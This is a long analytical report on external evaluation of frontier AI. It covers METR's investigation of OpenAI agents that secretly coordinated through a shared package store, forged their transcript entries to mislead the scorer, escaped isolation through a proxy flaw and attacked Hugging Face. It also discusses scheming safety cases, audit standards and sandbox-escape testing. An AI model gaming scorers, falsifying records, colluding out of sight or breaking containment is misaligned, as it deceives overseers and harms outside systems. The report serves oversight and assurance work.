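METR's most detailed account of its evidence concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how their understanding changed as OpenAI gave them more data.

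OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

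On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and roughly 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed that OpenAI either provide much broader data or, if it preferred to move faster, accept a report that clearly described what was missing. OpenAI chose the faster option.

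During the second visit, the investigators measured what was missing by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They couldn't find most of them. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and found that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's name. They already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300.

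There is no sign that OpenAI chose the early transcripts to mislead anyone. It had searched for signs of the steps in the break-in, which was a sensible way to study the break-in but was likely to miss other things the agents were doing. With the fuller set, the investigators could trace the large joint projects to fool the benchmark's scorer, which had led to the attack. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken to be a stage of one of these projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that directed hundreds of others.

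The investigators repeated the completeness test on the new set with 100 messages. They found the exact command that wrote 93 of them, identified the likely author of another six, and failed to trace one. They estimated from this that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90%, because some were cut short or had gaps. The sample is fairly small, and one miss would not be very surprising even if the true coverage were only about 97%. But the method is good because it compares two records made in different ways. To hide an agent, someone would have had to remove it from the transcripts and also delete its messages from the board. The test can't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere, although the investigators' other searches suggested that such agents were a small share.

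At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, also contain falsified entries. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had solved the task, so they found ways to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, and they acknowledge that better falsification would have been harder to find. A developer can therefore hand over its complete records in good faith and still give an evaluator false evidence.

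The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Its analysis filled more than a thousand pages, contained errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent being analyzed. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Having another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts might have reduced this risk, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

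The table shows how the investigators knew some of the main facts. They didn't see any of the events themselves, and they couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Recomputed from OpenAI's copy of the board |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Recomputed from transcripts that GPT-5.6 Sol sorted |
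| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified commands | Found in the transcripts, with GPT-5.6 Sol's help |
| The transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the board's activity | Recomputed from a sample of 100 messages |
| OpenAI did not redact the transcripts | Told; the investigators noticed no redactions |
| This board carried at least 95% of the agents' messages through the software store | Told; consistent with what they saw, but not carefully checked |
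| OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July | Told |
| The main model was not intended for production | Told |

OpenAI's influence on the scope may matter more than any item in the table. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation therefore did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training since May or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Even if the report is accurate, it is little help in judging whether the incident could happen again.

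OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important without acknowledgement. Wijk and colleagues also admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, and most outside evaluators probably face the same pressure.

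Despite these limits, the investigation gave outsiders information they would otherwise have lacked. The Decoder had relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

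OpenAI published its own report the same day and said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped it validate its understanding. The investigators did not see that report before publication or try to confirm it. The two reports are less independent than they look. OpenAI's was partly informed by the outside investigation, and both draw on OpenAI's records, so an error in those records could lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

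### A safety case reviewed from the outside

Reviewers who get no internal records can still examine a developer's argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an argument that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

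DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and it presents tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities. If a model needs both, lacking either is enough to make it safe from this danger. But if a model could cause severe harm without great stealth, even perfect evidence that Gemini isn't stealthy would not show that it is safe in this respect.

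Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. They read it separately before discussing it, so they wouldn't all settle on the same concerns. Then they worked out for themselves how a model inside Google might cause harm, examined the argument step by step, weighed the test results, and wrote three arguments against the case. They were in contact with DeepMind only to clarify the main claim at the start and to let the company comment on a draft near the end.

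The reviewers found little support for DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm without stealth. DeepMind labels its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to human employees. They offered counterexamples, including CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. That damage required no stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls.

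The CrowdStrike example is persuasive. It was an accident, but a model could presumably submit the same kind of update to cause the same damage. The reviewers' other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because it doesn't meet their own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

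They judged the tests more favorably. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also found no proof that ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model.

Several questions remained open because the published document didn't contain the answers:

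- The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.
- They did not know whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind might have had a detailed analysis of hazards that it didn't publish.

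Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standards for a real deployment decision, which would be unfair if DeepMind never used the document to make one. They state which standard they applied and praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument. They criticize that argument, but their findings are not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The reviewers also think that closer contact with DeepMind would have saved work. With a quick way to ask questions, they could have rejected the case early, requested the missing analysis and waited for it. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind may already have had. They name METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, from October 2025 and March 2026, as the closest comparable work, and think one of the main differences is that they had less contact with the developer than METR did.

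### The Boeing 737 MAX

An assessment that was accurate when the manufacturer wrote it can also be wrong by the time the regulator relies on it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor.

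Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed and move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to Indonesian accident investigators' 2019 report on the first crash. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents that detailed the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

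The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. It also found that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. In its final report in 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed both Boeing's conduct and the FAA's oversight.

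Relying on a manufacturer's analysis was not unreasonable in itself, since no regulator can repeat all the engineering behind an airliner. But the design changed, and nothing made the people relying on the old description check it again. The FAA had far more legal power than any AI evaluator has, and its own staff had part of the missing information. The power to demand documents is therefore of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know that a document is out of date.

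AI models change much faster than aircraft. Apollo Research, for example, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, so anyone applying its results to the released model has to assume that the last changes didn't matter. An evaluator could reduce this risk by recording the exact version and settings it tested and requiring the developer to report later changes that might affect the result. The developer would not report changes it considers unimportant, which is a reason for the evaluator to see a list of all changes and decide for itself.

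### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an evaluation report usually can't tell how much the evaluator had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The levels rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a company could do badly in an audit with a high assurance level.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What remains on trust | Status in January 2026 |
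|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems, with much of the information from the company | A great deal, including many of the company's statements | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and more of the company as a whole | Less, though the auditor still relies on some statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
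| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Very little | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at AAL-2 may be able to say that the records it saw support the company's claims. At AAL-4, the highest level, it would also have to show that the company hadn't kept a second set of records or trained a model on computers it never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make this possible, but for now readers should assume that any audit of an AI developer could miss a determined deception.

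The investigation at OpenAI is difficult to place on this scale. The investigators had much more access to transcripts and staff than evaluators typically get in a test before release, and they checked whether their data was complete instead of accepting OpenAI's word. In those respects the investigation resembled AAL-2. But it covered only a few weeks of one incident and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and decisions, whereas AAL-2 calls for a more complete view of the company. A single grade for the whole report would hide these differences, so grading each conclusion separately would be more informative.

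Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion if any assumption stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. Automatic withdrawal would have cancelled the earlier assessment of MCAS when the system was expanded, provided someone had told the regulator about the change.

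### Embedded assessments

An evaluator who works inside the company can trace the evidence closer to its source. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that such evaluators usually work at the developer's offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They identify two embedded assessments so far: a three-week exercise by one METR employee at Anthropic in March 2026, and the investigation at OpenAI.

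This kind of access should help most with selection. An embedded evaluator can search the logs itself and follow up on anything odd, without guessing in advance what to request. It can watch a live monitoring system and see whether staff respond to its alerts. It can ask the engineer who built a dataset what the dataset leaves out. At OpenAI, the investigators could talk to researchers and request data but couldn't search the infrastructure themselves. If they had been able to, they might have discovered on the first day that they were missing most of the activity.

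A developer can also let someone examine a sensitive system in person, in a supervised room, even if it would never send a copy to another organisation. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who already knows the systems and has agreed terms in advance could start work much sooner after an incident. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack.

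Working on site helps evaluators less with the other steps. They are no better able to spot a falsified log unless they can compare it with a second record. They also have just as much material to review, so they will still depend on AI models to read most of it. And a developer with broad rights to redact can still influence what the public learns.

Charnock and colleagues list three drawbacks for a developer that hosts outside evaluators: the visitors may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, they may uncover something legally or publicly damaging, and they take up staff time. The developer can supervise visitors, limit what they take away, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Standard contracts would reduce the need for negotiation. But each restriction also limits the evaluator, and constant supervision may discourage staff from speaking freely.

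They recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring and restriction of agents inside the company and the alignment of the models. A developer that refuses a request for information should give its reasons. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control, and state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. Serious problems that the company leaves unresolved should go to its board or another oversight body. These are sensible terms, and the ones on redaction and refusals would have made the OpenAI report easier to judge.

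Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not promise access.

It is less clear how much of the ongoing arrangement has begun. METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins was already under contract when Amodei announced his commitment, so it is not evidence that the arrangement has started. METR's November report on Anthropic is a further sign that the two cooperate, but it doesn't by itself show whether an evaluator has a permanent place in the company.

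Working closely with a developer could also weaken an evaluator's independence. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for months may come to like them, adopt the company's assumptions, and feel uncomfortable publishing harsh findings. The IEEE standard describes a similar trade-off for verifiers who work alongside developers. Waiting periods and disclosure of financial ties help with the most obvious conflicts of interest. Rotating staff, or having a second, outside organisation review the draft, might help with subtler ones.

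An evaluator's dependence on future access may be harder to deal with than friendship. Wijk and colleagues felt this pressure after six days, although OpenAI had not paid for their assessment. A long-term arrangement would ease the pressure if the developer couldn't end it over a critical report. If the developer could end it at any time, the evaluator would have more to lose than a short-term visitor, and more reason to be careful about what it publishes.

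## Assigning each check to a named party

A responsibility register is a shared table that lists each property to be checked, the party that must check it, the evidence that party must produce, and the date or event at which the check expires. For some properties, it also names a second checker. One entry in such a table could have settled whether Anthropic or Irregular had to test the network connection.

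### From a safety claim to a list of properties

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to measure how well a new model can hack with its safeguards off. Both companies want to be able to claim that no run will affect a real system. Nobody can check that claim directly before the runs begin, so the first step is to work out how it could be false. The model would have to reach a real system. It would also need a reason to attack that system, such as the system sharing a name with its target or the model being unable to finish its assigned task. And the attack would have to do damage before anyone stopped it. Each condition yields one or more properties to check.

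A property is only useful here if someone can describe an observation that would prove it false. For example, "No test machine can open a connection to a public address" is fine because one successful connection would refute it. "The environment is secure" is too vague, since people could disagree about what would count against it.

The next step is to give each property one owner: an organisation and a person within it, listed with their job title. The owner has to be able to observe the property and get problems with it fixed. Writing "both companies" in the owner column recreates the situation in the free-riding example, where each party checks only some of the time. If two parties should check, the second should be listed in a separate column and produce its own evidence.

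When one organisation has several roles, a check can easily be assigned to the wrong party. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by a firm that audits AI systems, explains the roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. The responsible party owns what is being examined, and a measurer or evaluator measures it against criteria. The engaging party commissions the work, the practitioner gives the conclusion, and the intended users rely on it. A contractor that runs a hacking test, such as Irregular, is the evaluator of the model, but it is also the responsible party for its own test machines. People who think of Irregular only as the outside evaluator will probably forget to ask who evaluates those machines.

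The owner then needs to know what evidence to produce. A log of failed connection attempts from every configuration is better evidence than a ticked box because it shows what the owner did and when. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, argues that every evaluation should leave a record of this kind, like those software companies keep of which version ran, with which settings, and who approved it. A contractor that discovers a faulty setting three months later can then tell each customer whether their runs used it. With such records, Anthropic might have avoided part of its search through 481 million transcripts.

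The last entry is the date or event at which the check lapses. A date suits things that change gradually without anyone deciding to change them, such as which web domains are taken, and an event suits things that somebody changes on purpose, such as network settings.

### An illustrative register

The table below is an illustrative register for the imaginary evaluation described above. A real register would probably need more rows.

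| Property | Owner | Evidence | Second checker | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test machine can reach the internet | Contractor: infrastructure lead | Log of failed connection attempts from every configuration | Developer, using its own test from inside the environment | Before each evaluation; after any network change |
| No fictional name matches a real company or domain | Contractor: scenario designer | Dated search results for each name and close variants | None while the network is sealed; developer if it is open | Before each run |
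| The model can reach its target and solve the task | Contractor: scenario designer | Full solution carried out from the model's starting point | None | After any change to the scenario |
| The prompt names the permitted targets and forbids all others | Developer: evaluation lead | Final text of the prompt | Contractor, comparing the text with the actual setup | After any change to the prompt or setup |
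| The live monitor catches forbidden connections | Contractor: monitoring lead | Alert triggered by a harmless planted connection | Developer | With each new model or monitor version |
| The person on duty can stop every run within five minutes | Contractor: operations manager | Timed drill | Developer, which tests that it can cut off the model | With each new shift or stop procedure |
| Both companies can trace any run to its settings | Contractor: records manager | Settings retrieved for ten runs picked at random | Developer, which picks the runs | After any change to the logging |
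| Containment holds when the model, tools and monitor run together | Developer: head of evaluations | Supervised trial in which the model tries to escape | Outside security firm | After any change to any part |

The developer writes the prompt and so is responsible for it, but only the contractor knows whether it describes the machines correctly. Under the register, the contractor would therefore compare the prompt with the setup before the first run.

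The task counts as solvable only if someone has solved it in the actual environment, starting where the model starts and using only the model's tools. A solution that worked on the designer's laptop isn't enough, because the target might be offline on the test network. The scenario designer could automate this check and easily repeat it after every change.

Deciding who can stop the runs is more awkward. The contractor's staff will usually notice trouble first, but they may have only two or three days to finish, and a false alarm could annoy a customer. If they need the developer's permission to stop, they will hesitate. In the illustration, the person on duty can therefore stop everything without asking, and the developer can separately stop the runs by cutting off access to its own model.

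A different person should decide whether to restart. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) treats shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before agents resume as separate practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies call for shutdown policies that cover misbehaving agents, failed controls and monitoring outages. Before a restart, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted connections and shutdown mechanisms work. The National Law Review adds that work should start or resume only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk.

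UK AISI did roughly this after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the evaluations. It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could decide this alone because it ran the environment, but a developer and a contractor would have to agree in advance on who decides.

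The American guidance applies to both developers and external evaluators, so it does not settle which of them should do each check. Each could read about a sensible practice and conclude that it was the other's job.

### What auditors do with each other's work

The register leaves open who is to blame if the owner uses someone else's work and that work is wrong. Financial auditors have relied on other people's checks for much longer than AI evaluators have, and their rules answer this question.

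Suppose a company's internal auditors have already tested whether managers approve every large payment. The external auditor has to give an opinion on the accounts and would rather not repeat all of that work. ISA 610, an international auditing standard, lets the external auditor use the work only if it judges the internal auditors to be objective, competent and systematic. The external auditor then decides how much of the work to use, and has to do more itself where serious errors are more likely or the work takes more judgement. Next it tests the internal auditors' work, partly by re-performance, repeating a sample of the checks to see whether the results hold. It must also consider whether it has done enough of the audit itself to justify an opinion. It alone is responsible for that opinion, however much of the internal auditors' work it uses.

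An external AI evaluator could treat a developer's test results the same way, remaining the owner of the property and using the results as part of the evidence. METR followed part of this procedure in its review of Amazon's Nova Premier when it re-scored the model's work by hand. OpenAI's answers to METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5 are harder to fit into this procedure, because METR couldn't test the work behind them.

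AS 1206, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), applies when a second firm audits part of a company, such as a subsidiary, and the lead auditor doesn't want to take responsibility for that part. The lead auditor tells the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility, and gets written confirmation that the firm is independent and licensed. The two firms coordinate their work. The lead auditor's public report then states which part the other firm audited and how large that part is, for instance as a share of assets or revenue. US securities rules also require the company to file the other firm's report. If the lead auditor can't meet these conditions, it has to cover that part in some other way, limit its opinion or withdraw.

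International auditing standards mostly rule out this kind of division. Under ISA 600, the auditor of a group of companies keeps sole responsibility and normally doesn't mention the other firms in its report. Readers learn more when auditors divide responsibility openly, but a lead auditor with sole responsibility has more reason to check the other firms' work.

System cards already resemble an open division, because they credit particular results to Gray Swan, SecureBio or Irregular. But they usually don't show what share of the safety checks each outsider did, and outsiders don't always publish their own reports. A reader of the Astra card can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI or Irregular takes responsibility for the isolation of Irregular's machines. Under rules like AS 1206, Irregular would report on its own machines and explain how it tested them.

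System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports may be the best model for a contractor with many customers. Thousands of employers might use the same payroll company, and it would be wasteful for every employer's auditor to inspect it. The payroll company hires one auditor, who examines its controls and writes a report for all the customers. Some reports cover only the design of the controls on a given date. For others, known as Type 2 reports, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually six months to a year.

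These reports list controls that the customer has to run. For example, a payroll company can calculate wages correctly and still pay someone who has left, unless the employer removes that person from the payroll. The auditor's conclusion assumes that customers run these controls. The report also has to account for subcontractors, such as the cloud provider that hosts the payroll software. In the "inclusive" method, the auditor examines the subcontractor's relevant controls too. In the "carve-out" method, the report explicitly excludes them, and customers have to look elsewhere for assurance about them.

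Irregular tested models for at least four developers in the same environment. One such report could have served all of them, and its list of customer controls might have included "confirm that your prompt matches our network settings." If Irregular rents its servers, the report would also have to specify whether it covers the cloud provider's firewall. A Type 2 report covers a past period, so it would not replace a connection test on the day of the evaluation. Customers would also have to read the list of controls for the report to help them.

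### Three sets of rules for outside testers

Several organisations published rules for outside evaluations in 2026. In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners to commit to a set of practices, which apply in full when partners run cyber evaluations on their own systems. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) appeared on 29 May, before the break-ins became public. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from September, addressed to all leading AI companies, with more than 100 signatories. The table compares whom each makes responsible.

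| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify network isolation | Names no party | Not covered | Not covered |
| Have the model try to escape before the evaluation | Evaluation partner | Not covered | Not covered |
| Search for real companies with the fictional name | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Evaluation partner | Evaluator, as a check on the score | Not covered |
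| State the boundaries in the prompt | Names no party | Not covered | Not covered |
| Monitor the runs live | Evaluator | Not covered | Not covered |
| Stop a run that exceeds its scope | The monitor ends it; names no person | Not covered | Not covered |
| Decide on exceptions for internet access | Anthropic, with the evaluator | Not covered | Not covered |
| Report the methods and limits of the test | Not covered | Evaluator | Evaluator, with the company's help |
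| Keep the evaluator independent | Not covered | Not covered | Companies and evaluators |

Anthropic's practices come closest to a register of who performs each check, because they state which checks its partners must do. Partners must confirm that each task is solvable. Before the evaluation, they must have the model probe its sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to break out. They must also continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

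The sentence on isolation, "This configuration should be verified before every evaluation begins," is less clear about who does the verifying. Anthropic wrote the list for its partners, so the partner is probably meant to do it. But both companies left isolation untested earlier in the year, so it is odd to leave the responsibility implied. "The partner tests the connection and sends Anthropic the log" would have removed the doubt. Anthropic could even require the log before giving the partner the key to the model, which the partner needs to start testing.

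The list also doesn't specify who must write the boundaries into the prompt. Anthropic wants prompts to give an instruction, such as not to access the internet, instead of stating that there is no internet access. This is good advice because the instruction still applies if the machines turn out to have a connection, while the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that everything it finds online is simulated. But whoever writes the prompt needs to know which targets are permitted, and in the Irregular cases one company had that knowledge and another wrote the prompt.

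The search for matching names is missing altogether, although a matching name contributed to Opus 4.7's break-in. Anthropic may have thought a sealed network makes the search unnecessary, which is mostly true. But Anthropic allows exceptions with internet access, and in those cases a matching name could again lead a model to attack a real company. Irregular's planned searches before each run may still cover its own evaluations.

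The practices also don't require evidence, so a partner that runs none of the checks could still tell Anthropic that it complies. Anthropic seems to have gone further internally. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and asked their owners to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments, and each of these had to be repaired and recertified before it could return to training. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct warnings as false alarms. A register could address this by recording who dismissed each warning and why.

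OpenAI's playbook is mainly about whether a score measures what it appears to measure. Under the playbook, evaluators should state the claim they are testing, describe the exact system and budget, and report how they looked for problems such as cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance and answers leaked into the training data. These problems can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the model's successes and METR excluded those where it had cheated.

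An unsolvable task can make a low score unreliable, as the playbook warns, and can also lead the model to look for another way in, as Anthropic expects. A contractor that had only the playbook might reasonably give a low priority to checking that tasks are solvable, since a few broken tasks rarely change an average much. The register needs only one row for solvability, but that row should mention both consequences.

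The playbook does not cover isolation, live monitoring or the authority to stop. OpenAI more or less acknowledged this gap in August, when it promised to review its approach to those subjects. Its May guidance does divide some work clearly. OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance out of a model and gives them reasoning records where they need them. Evaluators choose a suitable setup and examine samples for signs of trouble every time they run a test.

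The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum sets out who may act as a checker. An embedded evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings, and it should control its own text. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, give them access like that of highly privileged employees, protect them from retaliation, and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. The letter does not assign the checking of any property to a particular party, so a company could meet all these conditions with three excellent evaluators who each assumed that another was checking the network.

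The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard, as an example of suitable terms. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, publishes how it applies the standard. It discloses which versions of a model it could test and says in its public report if its access was insufficient. Developers may mark confidential business information for redaction, but not to hide poor performance. SecureBio also keeps some test questions from everyone outside the organisation and checks whether models do worse on those than on the questions it has shared. This helps because two parties using the same questions can miss the same problem.

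Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's rules on independence have large gaps. The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether staff on an evaluation work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but none specifically about a job they left last month, recent consulting, or a job offer. He points to METR's November report on Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". He cites METR's own disclosures for this, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed it. Scientific journals commonly look further back. *PNAS*, for example, asks for competing interests from the previous 48 months.

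Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November, OpenAI announced the AI company Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, and if it still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's investment might make an evaluator too harsh on a developer, which is probably less dangerous than being too lenient, but readers would want to know either way. A register could include a short note beside each second checker listing its ties to the developer and the developer's competitors over the past few years.

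### When a second check is worth its cost

Most rows in a register don't need a second checker, and paying for one everywhere would use up time and money that the important properties need. A second check is worth paying for if

chance of a flaw × first checker's miss rate × chance that the second catches what the first missed × loss > cost of the second check

Multiplying the first two terms gives the chance that a flaw exists and the first checker misses it. People are most likely to get the third term wrong. It is the second checker's success rate on flaws the first checker missed, which differs from its ordinary success rate because those flaws tend to be harder to catch. The loss is the average harm if the flaw goes unnoticed, including harm to people outside both companies.

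The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Second check | Chance of a flaw | First checker misses it | Second catches what the first missed | Loss | Worth up to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection test by the developer | 5% | 20% | 80% | $2 million | $16,000 | $500 |
| Name search, network sealed | 2% | 30% | 50% | $5,000 | $15 | $500 |
| Name search, network open | 2% | 30% | 50% | $2 million | $6,000 | $500 |
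| Expert attack on safeguards | 20% | 40% | 40% | $50 million | $1.6 million | $300,000 |
| Regrading by the same AI model | 20% | 20% | 5% | $1 million | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The connection test is an easy decision. Even if each of the three probabilities were half as large, the test would be worth $2,000 and cost $500. The decision about the expert attack is closer than it looks, because halving those probabilities reduces the attack's value to $200,000, which is less than its cost. A developer should try to get better estimates before deciding on the attack.

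The two name searches have identical probabilities, but only the one for the open network deserves a second checker. A matching name on an open network can send a model into a real company's database, while on a sealed network it wastes a run at worst. The right entry in one row of the register can therefore depend on another row, and whoever opens the network for realism has to reconsider the names.

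Regrading adds little because the second grader would repeat nearly all of the first one's mistakes. A different method is more likely to catch those mistakes, so a quick check of a new kind can easily be more useful than a laborious repetition.

The rule assumes that the first checker works just as hard after it learns about the second. If it doesn't, the benefit shrinks. In the expert-attack example, the first team misses 40% of flaws, and the second team's work reduces this to 24%. If the first team put in less effort and missed about 67%, the two together would miss 40%, and the developer would have spent $300,000 without catching any more flaws.

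Good inputs are hard to find. Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its own training environments, which suggests that flaws in such environments are common, but a contractor's test machines may be better or worse. Planting known flaws is one way to estimate the miss rates.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic has proposed pooled funding for evaluators, along with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. Fathom campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, and it criticises OpenAI's proposal because developers would choose and retain their own auditor. Fathom has an interest in the outcome, but the criticism is reasonable. A second checker that depends on the developer for its next contract may be less willing to report what the first one missed, which lowers the third term.

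### When every part has an owner and the whole has none

A complete register can still miss a flaw, because it divides the evaluation into parts and the flaw may come from how those parts interact. Suppose the contractor's infrastructure lead tests the network on Monday and finds it sealed. On Tuesday the monitoring lead opens a route so that alerts can reach the office. The scenario designer has skipped the second name search after hearing on Monday that the network was sealed. All three did what the register required of them, but the model can now reach a real company with the same name as its target.

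Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole system or organisation from an examination of one part. They argue that risk comes from the way software, computing hardware and management practices interact, so good tests of isolated components can't establish that a company is safe. They accept narrow audits, provided that the audits together cover everything. But nobody will know whether they do unless someone is assigned to compare them.

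The July attack on Hugging Face involved a gap of this sort. OpenAI's agents worked in an isolated environment, where a proxy server fetched the software packages they needed. According to SC Media, the agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in that proxy. A simple connection test would probably have indicated that the machines were sealed. Finding the flaw would have required testing the entire setup with something capable of attacking it. Anthropic now asks partners to do roughly this by having the model try to escape. But it has them do so without internet access, so the test can't fully cover an evaluation that later runs with a connection.

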